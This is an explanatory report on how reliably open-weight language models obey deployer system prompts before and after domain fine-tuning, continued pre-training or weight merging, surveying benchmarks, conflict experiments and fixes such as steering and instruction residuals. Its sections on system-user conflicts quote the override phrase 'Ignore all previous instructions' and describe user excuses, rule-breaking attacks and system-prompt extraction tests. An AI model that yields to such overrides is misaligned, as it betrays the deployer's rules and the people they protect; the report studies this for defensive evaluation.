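# Whether open-weight models still follow system prompts after domain fine-tuning or merging

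## What a system prompt is and how a model learns to obey it

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model's deployer (the company or public body using it) places before the conversation. It typically sets the model's role, its tone, the subjects it covers and what it must refuse. Many deployers build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, change and run within its licence. They often train it further on medical, legal or financial material, or merge it with a model that someone else has trained that way, and then use a system prompt to give the result a role. This specialised model may or may not follow the prompt as reliably as its parent model, the one it came from.

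### From messages to a string

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website. In the system prompt, the chain tells the assistant to answer in plain English, never give doses, and refer emergencies to a phone line. A customer then asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and how much to take. The software around the model stores these as a list of two messages, each with a role label: "system" for the pharmacy's rules and "user" for the question. A third label, "assistant", will mark the model's replies.

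A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, must therefore convert the list of labelled messages into one sequence. In the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation sets out, the pharmacy's string would open with a token that marks the start of the text. The word "system" would come next, between two special tokens, followed by two lines that the pharmacy didn't write, giving the model's knowledge cut-off and today's date. The pharmacy's rules would follow word for word, then a token that closes the turn. The word "user" would come next, between the same two special tokens, followed by the question and another closing token. The string would end with the word "assistant" between the same two special tokens.

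The model continues the string from that point until it produces a closing token. The software extracts the new text and shows it to the customer. If the customer writes again, the software normally adds the reply and the new question to the end of the string, then runs the whole string, including the pharmacy rules, through the model.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", but the format of that sequence matters. If the software omits the tokens at the end of the prompt that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different role markers, and the guide warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. A specialised model that seems to ignore its system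 prompt may therefore be running with the wrong template, which is much easier to fix than lost training.

Templates can also insert text the user didn't write. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the Qwen2.5 models have a default system prompt that names the model and its maker, Alibaba Cloud, while Qwen3 has none. A test "without a system prompt" may therefore differ between the two.

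Nothing in the string enforces the pharmacy's rules, which pass through the same network as the customer's question. Qwen's *Key Concepts* lists a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are ordinary pieces of text. The other three are control tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. No special token identifies the deployer, so only the word "system" after the start-of-turn token distinguishes the pharmacy's turn from the customer's.

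### Where obedience comes from

Developers usually release a model in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict text and has, in the words of Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, "no prompt format". Given the pharmacy's string, it would produce whatever plausibly comes next in a document of that kind, which could be an answer or another customer's question. The instruct model is the same network after further training on conversations that are already in template form and have replies that fit the instructions. For Llama 3 this took 10 million hand-annotated examples, according to Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. The model "obeys" a system prompt only in the sense that, after enough examples in which the reply respects the text of the system turn, such a reply becomes the likely continuation.

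Jindal and colleagues also measured how much this training adds. They gave the base and instruct versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a set of prompts with format instructions in the user's message. The base model satisfied every instruction in 9.06% of the prompts, and the instruct model did so in 35.30%. Because the two models have the same architecture, the researchers could subtract the base model's weights from the instruct model's, and they called the difference the instruction residual. They then added it to a base model that they had trained further on recent news articles. That model scored slightly above the original instruct model, with no instruction training of its own.

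The most telling evidence on system prompts comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to stop two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models from affirming falsehoods when the system prompt pushed them to. One method kept that system prompt in place and trained the model to reproduce the answer it had given without it. Training for 500 steps, with one example per step, removed almost all of the false answers, but the models also stopped following harmless system prompt instructions, including instructions to keep secrets. Standard capability benchmarks did not detect this problem, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. Ordinary domain data rarely pairs system prompts so systematically with replies that ignore them, but the problem appeared after only a few hundred examples, none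 of which told the model to disobey.

Developers also treat obedience to system prompts as something they can strengthen. Qwen advertised its 2.5 release as "more resilient to the diversity of system prompts", which suggests that the architecture doesn't guarantee obedience.

Specialisation changes these same weights, by one or more of the following methods:

- Continued pre-training is further next-token training on raw domain text, such as drug reference books, without questions and answers.
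- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, for instance pharmacists' replies to patients.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way of doing such training. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on W + ΔW.
- Merging makes one model by arithmetic on the weights of two or more related models. Adding an instruction residual is a simple case.

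LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still weaken a model's obedience to its system prompt because the model runs on the sum of those weights and the adapter's update. Tang and Khanna produced context blindness using LoRA adapters.

### Three abilities that can fail separately

"Follows its system prompt" covers at least three abilities, and the pharmacy needs all of them.

One form of obedience is following an instruction that a program can check. If the pharmacy adds a rule that no answer may exceed 80 words, a program can count the words to determine whether an answer complies.

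A model must also give the system prompt priority over a user who contradicts it. Suppose the system prompt forbids giving doses, and a customer writes that she is a nurse, that the rule does not apply to her, and that she wants the number. A model that is able to withhold the dose may still give it to her. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that eight instruct models met format and style constraints at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed them. When the user demanded the opposite, the system prompt prevailed in 10% to 96% of trials.

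The pharmacy also needs the assistant to keep its persona throughout a conversation. An assistant can use plain English and give no doses in its first answer, then slide into clinical vocabulary and milligrams by the thirtieth, even though no one asked it to drop the role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) calls this gradual departure from an assigned role "persona drift" and cites earlier work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suspect the cause is attention decay, in which the system prompt carries less weight relative to later text as the conversation grows. The evidence for the drift itself is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

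Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured the drift over much longer conversations. They put a persona in the system message of seven models and generated conversations of more than 100 rounds. They then cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked test questions with the conversation up to that point as history. Persona fidelity, mostly scored by another model, fell as the conversations went on, and the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. Even the longest conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the system message was still in the input when the persona faded.

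The same tests included checkable constraints. In conversations about the character itself, accuracy on these constraints fluctuated without a consistent trend, even as fidelity to the persona fell. In conversations about ordinary user tasks, accuracy and fidelity both declined. So, at least when the conversation was about the character, a word-count test run late in it would not have shown that the persona was fading. The personas were fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and a plainer professional role may well fade at a different pace.

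### IFEval, the usual measure

Most of the evidence on specialised models comes from a single test, IFEval, which uses instructions that a short program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) at Google introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to avoid costly human raters and unreliable model judges. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, no commas, or output in JSON, a structured data format. To make the prompts, the researchers attached one to three random instructions to a base request, removed illogical combinations, had a model rephrase the rest, and checked each prompt by hand.

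A reply gets a strict pass on an instruction if it satisfies the check exactly as written. Some strict failures are trivial. For example, an email that should end with a set phrase fails if the model puts the phrase in bold, because bolding adds asterisks. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of every reply, the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The reply passes if any version does. This allows a reply to pass when its only fault is an opening like "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a reply that really failed, such as an over-long answer that meets its word limit only after the first line is removed.

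Each rule then yields two percentages. The per-prompt score counts a prompt only if the reply satisfies all of its instructions, and the per-instruction score counts every instruction separately. A reply that meets two instructions out of three adds nothing to the former and two passes to the latter. These are the figures that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
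| Strict, per prompt | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Loose, per prompt | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Strict, per instruction | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Loose, per instruction | 85.37% | 59.11% |

Per-prompt scores are lower than per-instruction scores mostly because some prompts carry several instructions and a model must satisfy all of them to pass. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports 305 prompts with one instruction, 179 with two and 57 with three, for a total of 834 instructions. If a model satisfied each instruction independently with probability p, its per-prompt score would be (305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541. Setting p to GPT-4's strict per-instruction score of 83.57% gives 76.4%, and PaLM 2 S's 55.76% gives 43.5%, both within about half a point of the measured per-prompt scores. Anyone comparing a specialised model with its parent has to use the same measure for both.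 The Llama 3 instruct model that scored 35.30% above did so on the strict per-prompt measure, but the same replies score 53.36% on the loose per-instruction measure, so mixing the two could create an apparent loss of 18 points or hide a real one.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, create another scoring problem. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes an evaluation suite whose default settings run the checks over the reasoning as well as the answer. A reply told to avoid commas could then fail because of a comma in the reasoning, even if the answer has none. Scores from those settings are not comparable with scores for the final answer alone.

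A high score may also reflect practice on these particular 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models with as few as 2 billion parameters already scored above 80%. They wrote 58 new constraint types, called IFBench, on which leading models of the time scored below 50%. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 82.4 on IFEval to 28.9 on IFBench.

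IFEval's omissions are a larger problem for the pharmacy. Its instructions are in the user's message, so to use it on system prompts, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) had to split the prompts, moving the constraints into a system prompt and leaving the task in the user's message. IFEval has no prompts in which a user contradicts the deployer, and none that reach a thirtieth turn. None of its 25 instruction types sets an identity or a tone, and Zhou and colleagues gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction too unclear to check objectively. "Answer in plain English" has the same problem. Of the pharmacy's three rules, the ban on doses is the closest to something IFEval could score, but it would have to be reduced to a list of forbidden words, which would capture the rule poorly.

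Scores measured without a persona also don't carry over unchanged to a model that has been given a role. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran requests from real chat logs with and without a role phrase such as "as a data scientist", keeping the task and the IFEval-style constraints the same. The role lowered strict per-prompt accuracy by 17 to 30 points in all eight models they tested. Accuracy fell most on constraints on the reply's content and less on those on its outer structure, and longer replies did not explain the drop. The roles came from the user's message, so a persona in the system prompt could have a larger or smaller effect.

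## How well open-weight models follow system prompts before any change

Fine-tuning can't make a model stop following system prompts if the original model didn't follow them either. If a pharmacy's fine-tuned assistant gives out doses when its system prompt forbids it, the fine-tuning may be to blame, but the original instruct model might have done the same. Open-weight models usually follow a short, simple system prompt when nobody contradicts it, but many stop following it once a user asks for the opposite.

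### Separating ability from priority

Balp-Straffon and colleagues designed their experiment to tell a model that can't follow an instruction from one that follows somebody else's. They wrote 41 pairs of constraints that no single reply can satisfy together, such as JSON or plain English, past or present tense, and emojis or none. A program checks each constraint. They then gave every pair to eight instruct models in four arrangements:

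| Arrangement | System prompt | User's message | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | One constraint | The task | Obedience to the system prompt |
| User only | Empty | One constraint and the task | Obedience to the user |
| Conflict | One constraint | The opposite constraint and the task | Which side prevails |
| Same message | Empty | Both constraints and the task | Which constraint prevails without a system prompt |

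Each pair of conflicting instructions was tested with each instruction in the system prompt in turn, because models can favor one instruction wherever it appears. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models it tested favored lowercase text over capitals, so a test that always put the lowercase rule in the system prompt would overstate how well they follow system prompts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' design used 50 tasks and, in the conflict arrangement, 25 combinations of wording, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

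The system prompt prevailed in between 10% and 96% of conflict trials. The difficulty of the constraints can't explain this range, because every model nearly always followed the same constraints when nothing conflicted with them.

The conflict rate alone still doesn't show whether a model treats the system prompt as special. It might favour whichever instruction comes first, or whichever comes last. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore defined the System Authority Delta (SAD), using only the plainly worded prompts:

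SAD = (rate of following the system constraint in conflict) − (rate of following the first constraint when both are in the user's message)

Suppose a model follows "answer in JSON" 40% of the time when that instruction comes first of two in the user's message, and 60% of the time when it moves to the system prompt. Its SAD is +0.20. A value near zero means that the move makes no difference, and a negative value means that it weakens the instruction. The eight models fell into three groups:

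| Model | SAD | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Strengthens the instruction |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Strengthens the instruction |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Strengthens the instruction |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | None |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Weakens the instruction |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Weakens the instruction |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Weakens the instruction |

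Llama-3.1-8B also had the lowest conflict rate, 0.10. That makes it an awkward parent model for studying whether fine-tuning weakens obedience, because its rate in these trials can fall by at most ten percentage points. A pilot that used only this model could appear to show that fine-tuning did no harm. Gemma-4-31B's rate is high enough to show a much larger drop.

Wording greatly affected how well some models followed the system prompt. When the user's message opened with "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system prompt in 2% of trials or fewer, while Gemma-4-31B's compliance stayed high in all 25 combinations. Telling gpt-oss-20b that its configuration was locked and took absolute priority raised its compliance by 27 points, but the same sentence had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A sternly worded system prompt seems to help mainly when the model already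 tends to follow system prompts to some degree.

A model that notices the contradiction won't necessarily resolve it correctly. Gemma-3-27B remarked on the conflict in 34.3% of its replies, then picked a side more or less at random. Anyone reading transcripts by hand could easily mistake such remarks for obedience.

Geng and colleagues found much the same with fewer constraints. They combined 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints and tried several ways of presenting the system prompt. On average, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the system constraint in 9.6% of replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama in 10.1% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama in 16.4%. GPT-4o mini, a closed model, did best, at 45.8%. When given only one constraint, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time.

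They also put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, the Qwen model followed a chief executive's over an intern's 54.0% of the time, and 65.8% of the time it followed the one that 90% of experts endorsed. It followed the system prompt's constraint over the user's only 14.4% of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies, which pervade the text that models train on, influence them more than role labels do. The experts' endorsement seems to have had an effect, but 54.0% is close to an even split. Much of the contrast comes from the system prompt's rate being so far below 50%, which a preference for the later instruction could partly explain.

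All of these conflicts concern format, wording and style. One of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' system prompts called the rule "core to your identity", but the rule was still something like a ban on emojis. A model that drops JSON when a user objects might be either more or less likely to drop an identity.

### Templates without a system role

Gemma-3-27B's null result is probably due to its chat template, which has no system role. The software instead inserts the system prompt into the user's turn, so the conflict and same-message arrangements produce almost the same string, and the model can hardly treat them differently. If a deployer specialises a Gemma 3 model and gives it a system prompt, that prompt will likewise appear as text at the top of the user's message.

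In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) noted that DeepSeek R1's published template puts the system text at the start of the conversation with no token marking it as a system prompt. They took this as a sign that following system prompts had not been a priority for DeepSeek.

A chat template with a system role makes it possible for a model to distinguish the deployer from the user, but the model must also learn to act on the difference. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* shows a chat history that opens with a message in the "system" role, and Unsloth's guide to running the models, *Gemma 4*, lists that role as a change from older Gemma templates. Yet Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, had an SAD of −0.03.

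An earlier experiment supports this. In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) relabelled system-message text as user text and measured how much attention open-weight models paid to it. The relabelling barely changed the models' attention, and they concluded that obedience to system messages depends more on how developers build the training data.

### A signal that loses

Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to find out whether it sides with the user because it fails to register the conflict. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations just before the reply whether the model would follow the system or the user. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where chance is 0.50. A classifier given only the constraint pair, its direction and the style of wording reached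 0.80, so the activations held information beyond those surface features.

As the researchers acknowledge, that result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that is about to write JSON has to represent that fact somewhere. Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the probe directions for four conflicts at layer 12, then shifted the activations along the average direction while the model wrote its reply. Among coherent replies, compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

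The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 0.156, and no single conflict's probe did nearly as well as the average. The gain was also uneven, with compliance passing 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction and not changing in the other two. Some responses were wrongly counted as compliant. In one case, the steered model was told to use the present tense but switched to the future, and the checking program passed it because it found no past-tense verbs.

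The system prompt's instruction can still influence Llama-3.1-8B's reply, even though the model usually follows the user's instruction when the two conflict. This gives some reason to hope that obedience to system prompts lost in specialisation can be recovered, but the steering was tested on only one unmodified model and four conflicts.

### Realistic prompts

Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, Hugging Face's free chat service, and found an average of 5.1 guardrails in each, meaning rules with a clear pass or fail. They then adapted the system prompt of an adventure game to include between one and 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. The user's messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. All five models tested, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3 and R1, did reasonably well with a few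 rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. High compliance with a single rule is therefore a poor predictor of compliance with a long list of rules.

The RealGuardrails benchmark uses 14 system prompts based on real ones, each with an added rule to stay on task. It has 239 handwritten test cases. In some, the user's request fits the system prompt, and in others it plainly conflicts with the prompt but uses no attacker's tricks. In one case, the system prompt tells the model to help with sales emails and not engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined and restated its purpose, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email.

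The handwritten cases test something close to what a pharmacy would care about, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed only 47.3% of them. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, passed 50.2%, and GPT-4o passed 65.3%. Another 504 cases use five to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. Llama passed 61.9% of those. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time.

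Qin and colleagues introduced SysBench, a multi-turn test of how well models follow system prompts, in 2024. It has 500 system messages, each with a five-turn conversation, and GPT-4o scores the replies using human-written checklists. The constraints cover role and style as well as format, so SysBench comes closer than IFEval to measuring persona adherence. Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every relevant constraint in 46.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 70B in 60.3% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66.2%. Qwen2-7B met 81.0% of role constraints but only 43.3% of style constraints, so a model can keep to its role without keeping to the required style.

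Qin and colleagues also measured the share of conversations in which every reply so far had satisfied every constraint. In conversations whose turns depended on one another, Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 62.9% after one turn to 6.7% after five. Most of that drop would occur even if later replies were as good as the first, because a model that succeeded in 62.9% of replies, independently each time, would get through five in a row only 9.8% of the time (0.629⁵). For Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives 16.7%, and the measured figure was 17.7%. Qwen2.5-72B's measured figure was 16.3%, well below the expected 30.2%, so its later replies were probably worse than its first.

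Models' earlier mistakes contributed to later ones. Replacing a model's previous replies with correct ones generally improved its later replies, especially where the turns depended on one another. When an assistant breaks character, that reply thus stays in its input as an example for later turns.

Conflict between the user and the system message lowers compliance much less in SysBench than in the format tests. When the user's request contradicted the system message, Llama 3.1 8B still satisfied the system message in 42.3% of replies, against 48.2% when the two agreed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' figure for the same model under conflict was 10%. The most likely reason for the difference is that their users ordered the exact opposite of the rule, whereas many of the requests in SysBench only stray outside it. Scoring by a judge instead of a program may also contribute. A model has no single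 rate of obedience under conflict, so a deployer should test the kinds of conflict that its own users are likely to cause.

### Larger models are not always more obedient

Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested 16 models that read images as well as text. They paired questions about pictures with system messages that set a format, a style, background knowledge, limits on content or a way of handling the image. In half of the trials, the user told the model to ignore the rule. Another model judged the replies, with these rates of compliance:

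| Model | User agrees | User objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.8% | 19.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |

Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models followed the system message more often when the user agreed with it and less often when the user objected. Yeo and Kim suggest that the larger models had become better at following users, and that this worked against the deployer. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Gemma 4 family, where the SAD rose from −0.03 to +0.45 as the models grew. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model follows the system message or the user, and differences in training probably explain why the two families diverge.

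Yeo and Kim tried five ways to get Qwen3-VL-8B to break a rule in its system prompt. Explicitly ordering the model to drop the rule reduced compliance the most, but even a polite personal excuse cut it from 55.1% to 25.5%.

Constraints in the system message also made every model's answers less accurate, even when the user agreed with them. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the picture questions fell from 78.1% with a default prompt to 46.2% with a constraint. A deployer that tests medical or legal accuracy without its system prompt could therefore measure a level of accuracy that its customers won't get.

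Larger open-weight models have this problem too. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which compares 32 model configurations, reports a compliance rate of 52.1% or 57.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B when system and user instructions conflict, depending on how the user words the request. Many of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so for a newer parent model, it's safer to run the conflict trials than to rely on results from an older related model.

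### Training on system prompts

Mu and colleagues also tried to train models to follow system prompts better. Their supervised fine-tuning set had about 151,000 examples, many with detailed system prompts, including 18,497 built on the prompts they had collected. They then used about 30,000 pairs of replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. For the pairs they created themselves, GPT-4o supplied the good replies and a weaker model, Mistral 7B, supplied the bad ones.

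They applied each step to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separately and together. Besides RealGuardrails, they used a version of IFEval with the constraints in the system prompt, a set of rule-bound scenarios in which users try to break the rules, and a game in which attackers try to extract or bypass an access code. The figures are pass rates in per cent:

| Test | Unchanged | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
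|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 47.3 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| Distractors | 61.9 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| IFEval in the system prompt | 66.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Rules under attack | 54.9 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| Access-code game | 55.5 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 |

With both steps, the 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o mini on all five tests, which is strong evidence that small open-weight models can be trained to follow system prompts. But fine-tuning alone halved the score on distractors, even though the data had been chosen to teach models to follow system prompts. One possible reason is that seven of the data's eight sources contain only single-turn exchanges, while half of the distractor cases spread their examples over several turns. If data chosen for this purpose can lower the score that much, domain data without system prompts might also do harm.

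OpenAI has since released a dataset for the same purpose. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines correct behaviour by starting with all possible replies and keeping those that satisfy the highest-ranking message. It then narrows the set with each lower-ranking message in turn, skipping any message that would leave no reply. A user can therefore add to the deployer's rules but not cancel them. During training, an attacking model writes the conflicting messages and revises them against the current version of the model being trained, and a program scores the replies. Some tasks reward the model for answering harmless requests that look forbidden, because it could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

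This raised GPT-5-Mini from 82% to 89% on the handwritten RealGuardrails cases and from 92% to 96% on IFEval constraints in the system prompt. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. GPT-5-Mini is a closed model that already scored high, so an open-weight model that starts near 50% may not improve by the same amount.

### Restoring priority without training

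Because the weights are open, a deployer can also intervene while the model runs. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this with a method called V-Steer. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens in the prompt:

output = Σₜ αₜvₜ

Here αₜ is the attention the head pays to token t, and vₜ is the value vector, which holds the token's contribution. V-Steer first finds the heads in which the user's conflicting text promotes the next token more than the system's text does. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's constraint by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting text by 0.25. The software stores these vectors when it processes the prompt, so one edit lasts for the whole reply and adds about 1% to the time per token.

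Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 6.8% of Geng and colleagues' simplest conflicts between system and user instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 10.1%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised these rates only to 10.8% and 11.8%, while V-Steer raised them to 83.5% and 74.2%.

A deployer can't always know in advance which words in a user's message will conflict with the system prompt. A simpler variant strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, including the question. At full strength, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler setting kept the score at 64.2 and still achieved 60.6% compliance.

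Training remains better than V-Steer for some purposes. On a broader set of conflicts, V-Steer beat Mu and colleagues' training method on format rules for Llama-3.1-8B, 70.8% to 64.9%. On safety cases, such as attempts to extract the system prompt, it scored 39.1% against 85.5%. It also lowered scores by about eight points on safety tests in which the user and the system prompt agreed.

Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Mu and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on the handwritten cases from 47.3% to 57.7%, but did little for the version they had already trained with both steps.

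## What continued pre-training on domain text does to instruction-following

If the pharmacy's assistant knows too little about medicines, the most plentiful training material is raw text, such as drug reference books, patient leaflets and clinical guidelines. Continued pre-training on such text can make an instruct model much worse at following format instructions. The best-supported remedy is to train the base model on the text instead, then add the instruction training back by arithmetic on the weights. Nearly all the measurements of instruction-following concern format instructions in the user's message. No experiment tested a persona, or a system prompt that a user contradicts, so the evidence on whether a model would still follow the pharmacy's rules is indirect.

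### Why raw text weakens obedience

Continued pre-training minimises the same loss as the original pre-training:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is token t of a document, and the loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token that comes next. This loss includes every token in the document, whereas instruction training usually includes only the tokens of the reply, which the model predicts from a conversation formatted with a chat template.

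Suppose the training text includes a reference page on ibuprofen. Training adjusts the weights to make each word on the page more likely. The page has no system prompt or user request. If an adjustment happens to weaken the model's tendency to leave out doses when a system prompt includes "never give doses", the loss doesn't rise, so nothing in the training reverses the change. The model can therefore get worse at following system prompts even though no document tells it to disobey them.

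Domain text may also directly make a model less likely to follow instructions. Training on a page of frequently asked questions makes the model more likely to follow one question with another, and training on a drug reference that lists doses on every page makes it more likely to give a dose in milligrams after a drug's name. Both effects follow from the training loss, but nobody seems to have measured how much they contribute.

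### Running on past the answer

A small training choice can also undo what a model has learned about when to stop, as a case at Baidu shows. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued pre-training a model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores improved on fifteen of sixteen benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning problems.

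To check whether this apparent loss of reasoning was real, they examined 5,545 questions that had a fixed set of possible answers. The text that the scoring program extracted began with the correct answer in 50.39% of cases before the training and 69.25% after it. But the share of these correct replies that the scorer accepted fell from 99.82% to 37.34%, because the model kept writing after its answer. In about 60% of the replies with surplus text, that text opened with the token that marks the start of a web page in the training data, which means the model had gone on from its answer to a new document.

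The cause was that the training code masked the loss on the end-of-text token after every document, meaning that it left this token out of the sum above. The model received the token as input but was never trained to produce it. Li and colleagues restored that term, kept the data and settings the same, and repeated the run. BBH rose to 66.44, well above where it had started.

Their model was a pre-training checkpoint, so the case isn't direct evidence about instruct models. A pharmacy's engineers could still make the same mistake, and an assistant that can't end its reply will break an 80-word limit even if it interprets the rule correctly. Handling the end-of-text token correctly may not be enough for a chat model. Qwen's models, for example, use one token to end a document and another to end a turn, and raw documents contain only the document-ending token.

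### A controlled test on news articles

In 2024, Jindal and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment on instruct models. They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, too recent for the models to have seen, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of this text. They then ran IFEval and several knowledge and reasoning tests, including MMLU.

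| New tokens | IFEval, strict per prompt | Prompts passed, of 541 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.30% | 191 | 63.83% |
| 100 million | 29.21% | 158 | 66.04% |
| 500 million | 26.80% | 145 | 65.38% |
| 1 billion | 22.55% | 122 | 65.52% |

After a billion tokens of continued pre-training, the model passed 69 fewer prompts on strict IFEval, a drop of 12.75 percentage points. That was more than a third of the prompts it had originally passed, and nearly half of the loss came in the first 100 million tokens. Its MMLU score rose slightly. The paper reports a ten-point loss, but that figure averages IFEval with two knowledge tests and a mathematics test. (The paper lists 500 IFEval prompts, but its percentages only convert to whole numbers of prompts if there are 541.)

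GSM8K, a mathematics test, shows a similar pattern. The model's score fell from 75.06% to 68.01% under lenient scoring and from 74.98% to 55.42% under strict scoring, which also depends on the format of the answer. A large part of the apparent loss in mathematical ability under strict scoring was therefore a failure to format answers as expected.

The starting score of 35.30% is low for this model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts at 35.49% in the same paper, but Mu and colleagues measured 66.2% for it on a version of IFEval with the constraints in the system prompt. Most likely, the models in Jindal and colleagues' tests received each IFEval prompt as plain text, without the role markers used in their instruction training. Jindal and colleagues used EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a standard program for running benchmarks, which sends plain text unless the user switches on the chat template,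 and their description of the tests doesn't mention a template.

The comparison is still valid because every version of the model was tested the same way, but the size of the loss is less certain. Training on raw documents might well harm replies to prompts without the chat template more than replies to prompts with it. In that case, a deployed assistant's instruction-following would fall by less than a third. It could also fall by more, because a model that scores 66% has more room to drop. Anyone who repeats the test on a specialised model should check that the template is on for both the model and its parent.

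### Adding the instruction training back

The base model's strict IFEval score, by contrast, rose slightly from 9.06% to 9.80% after training on a billion tokens of the same news, because it had little instruction-following ability to lose. This suggests training the base model on the domain text first and adding instruction-following afterwards.

With B for the base model's weights and I for the instruct model's, the instruction residual is

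R = I − B

Training the base model on domain text changes its weights by some amount D, which gives B + D. Adding the residual gives

B + D + R = B + D + (I − B) = I + D

The remedy produces I + D, where I is the original instruct model and D is the update that the base model learned from the domain text. Training the instruct model directly produces I + D′, where D′ is the update that the instruct model learned from the same text.

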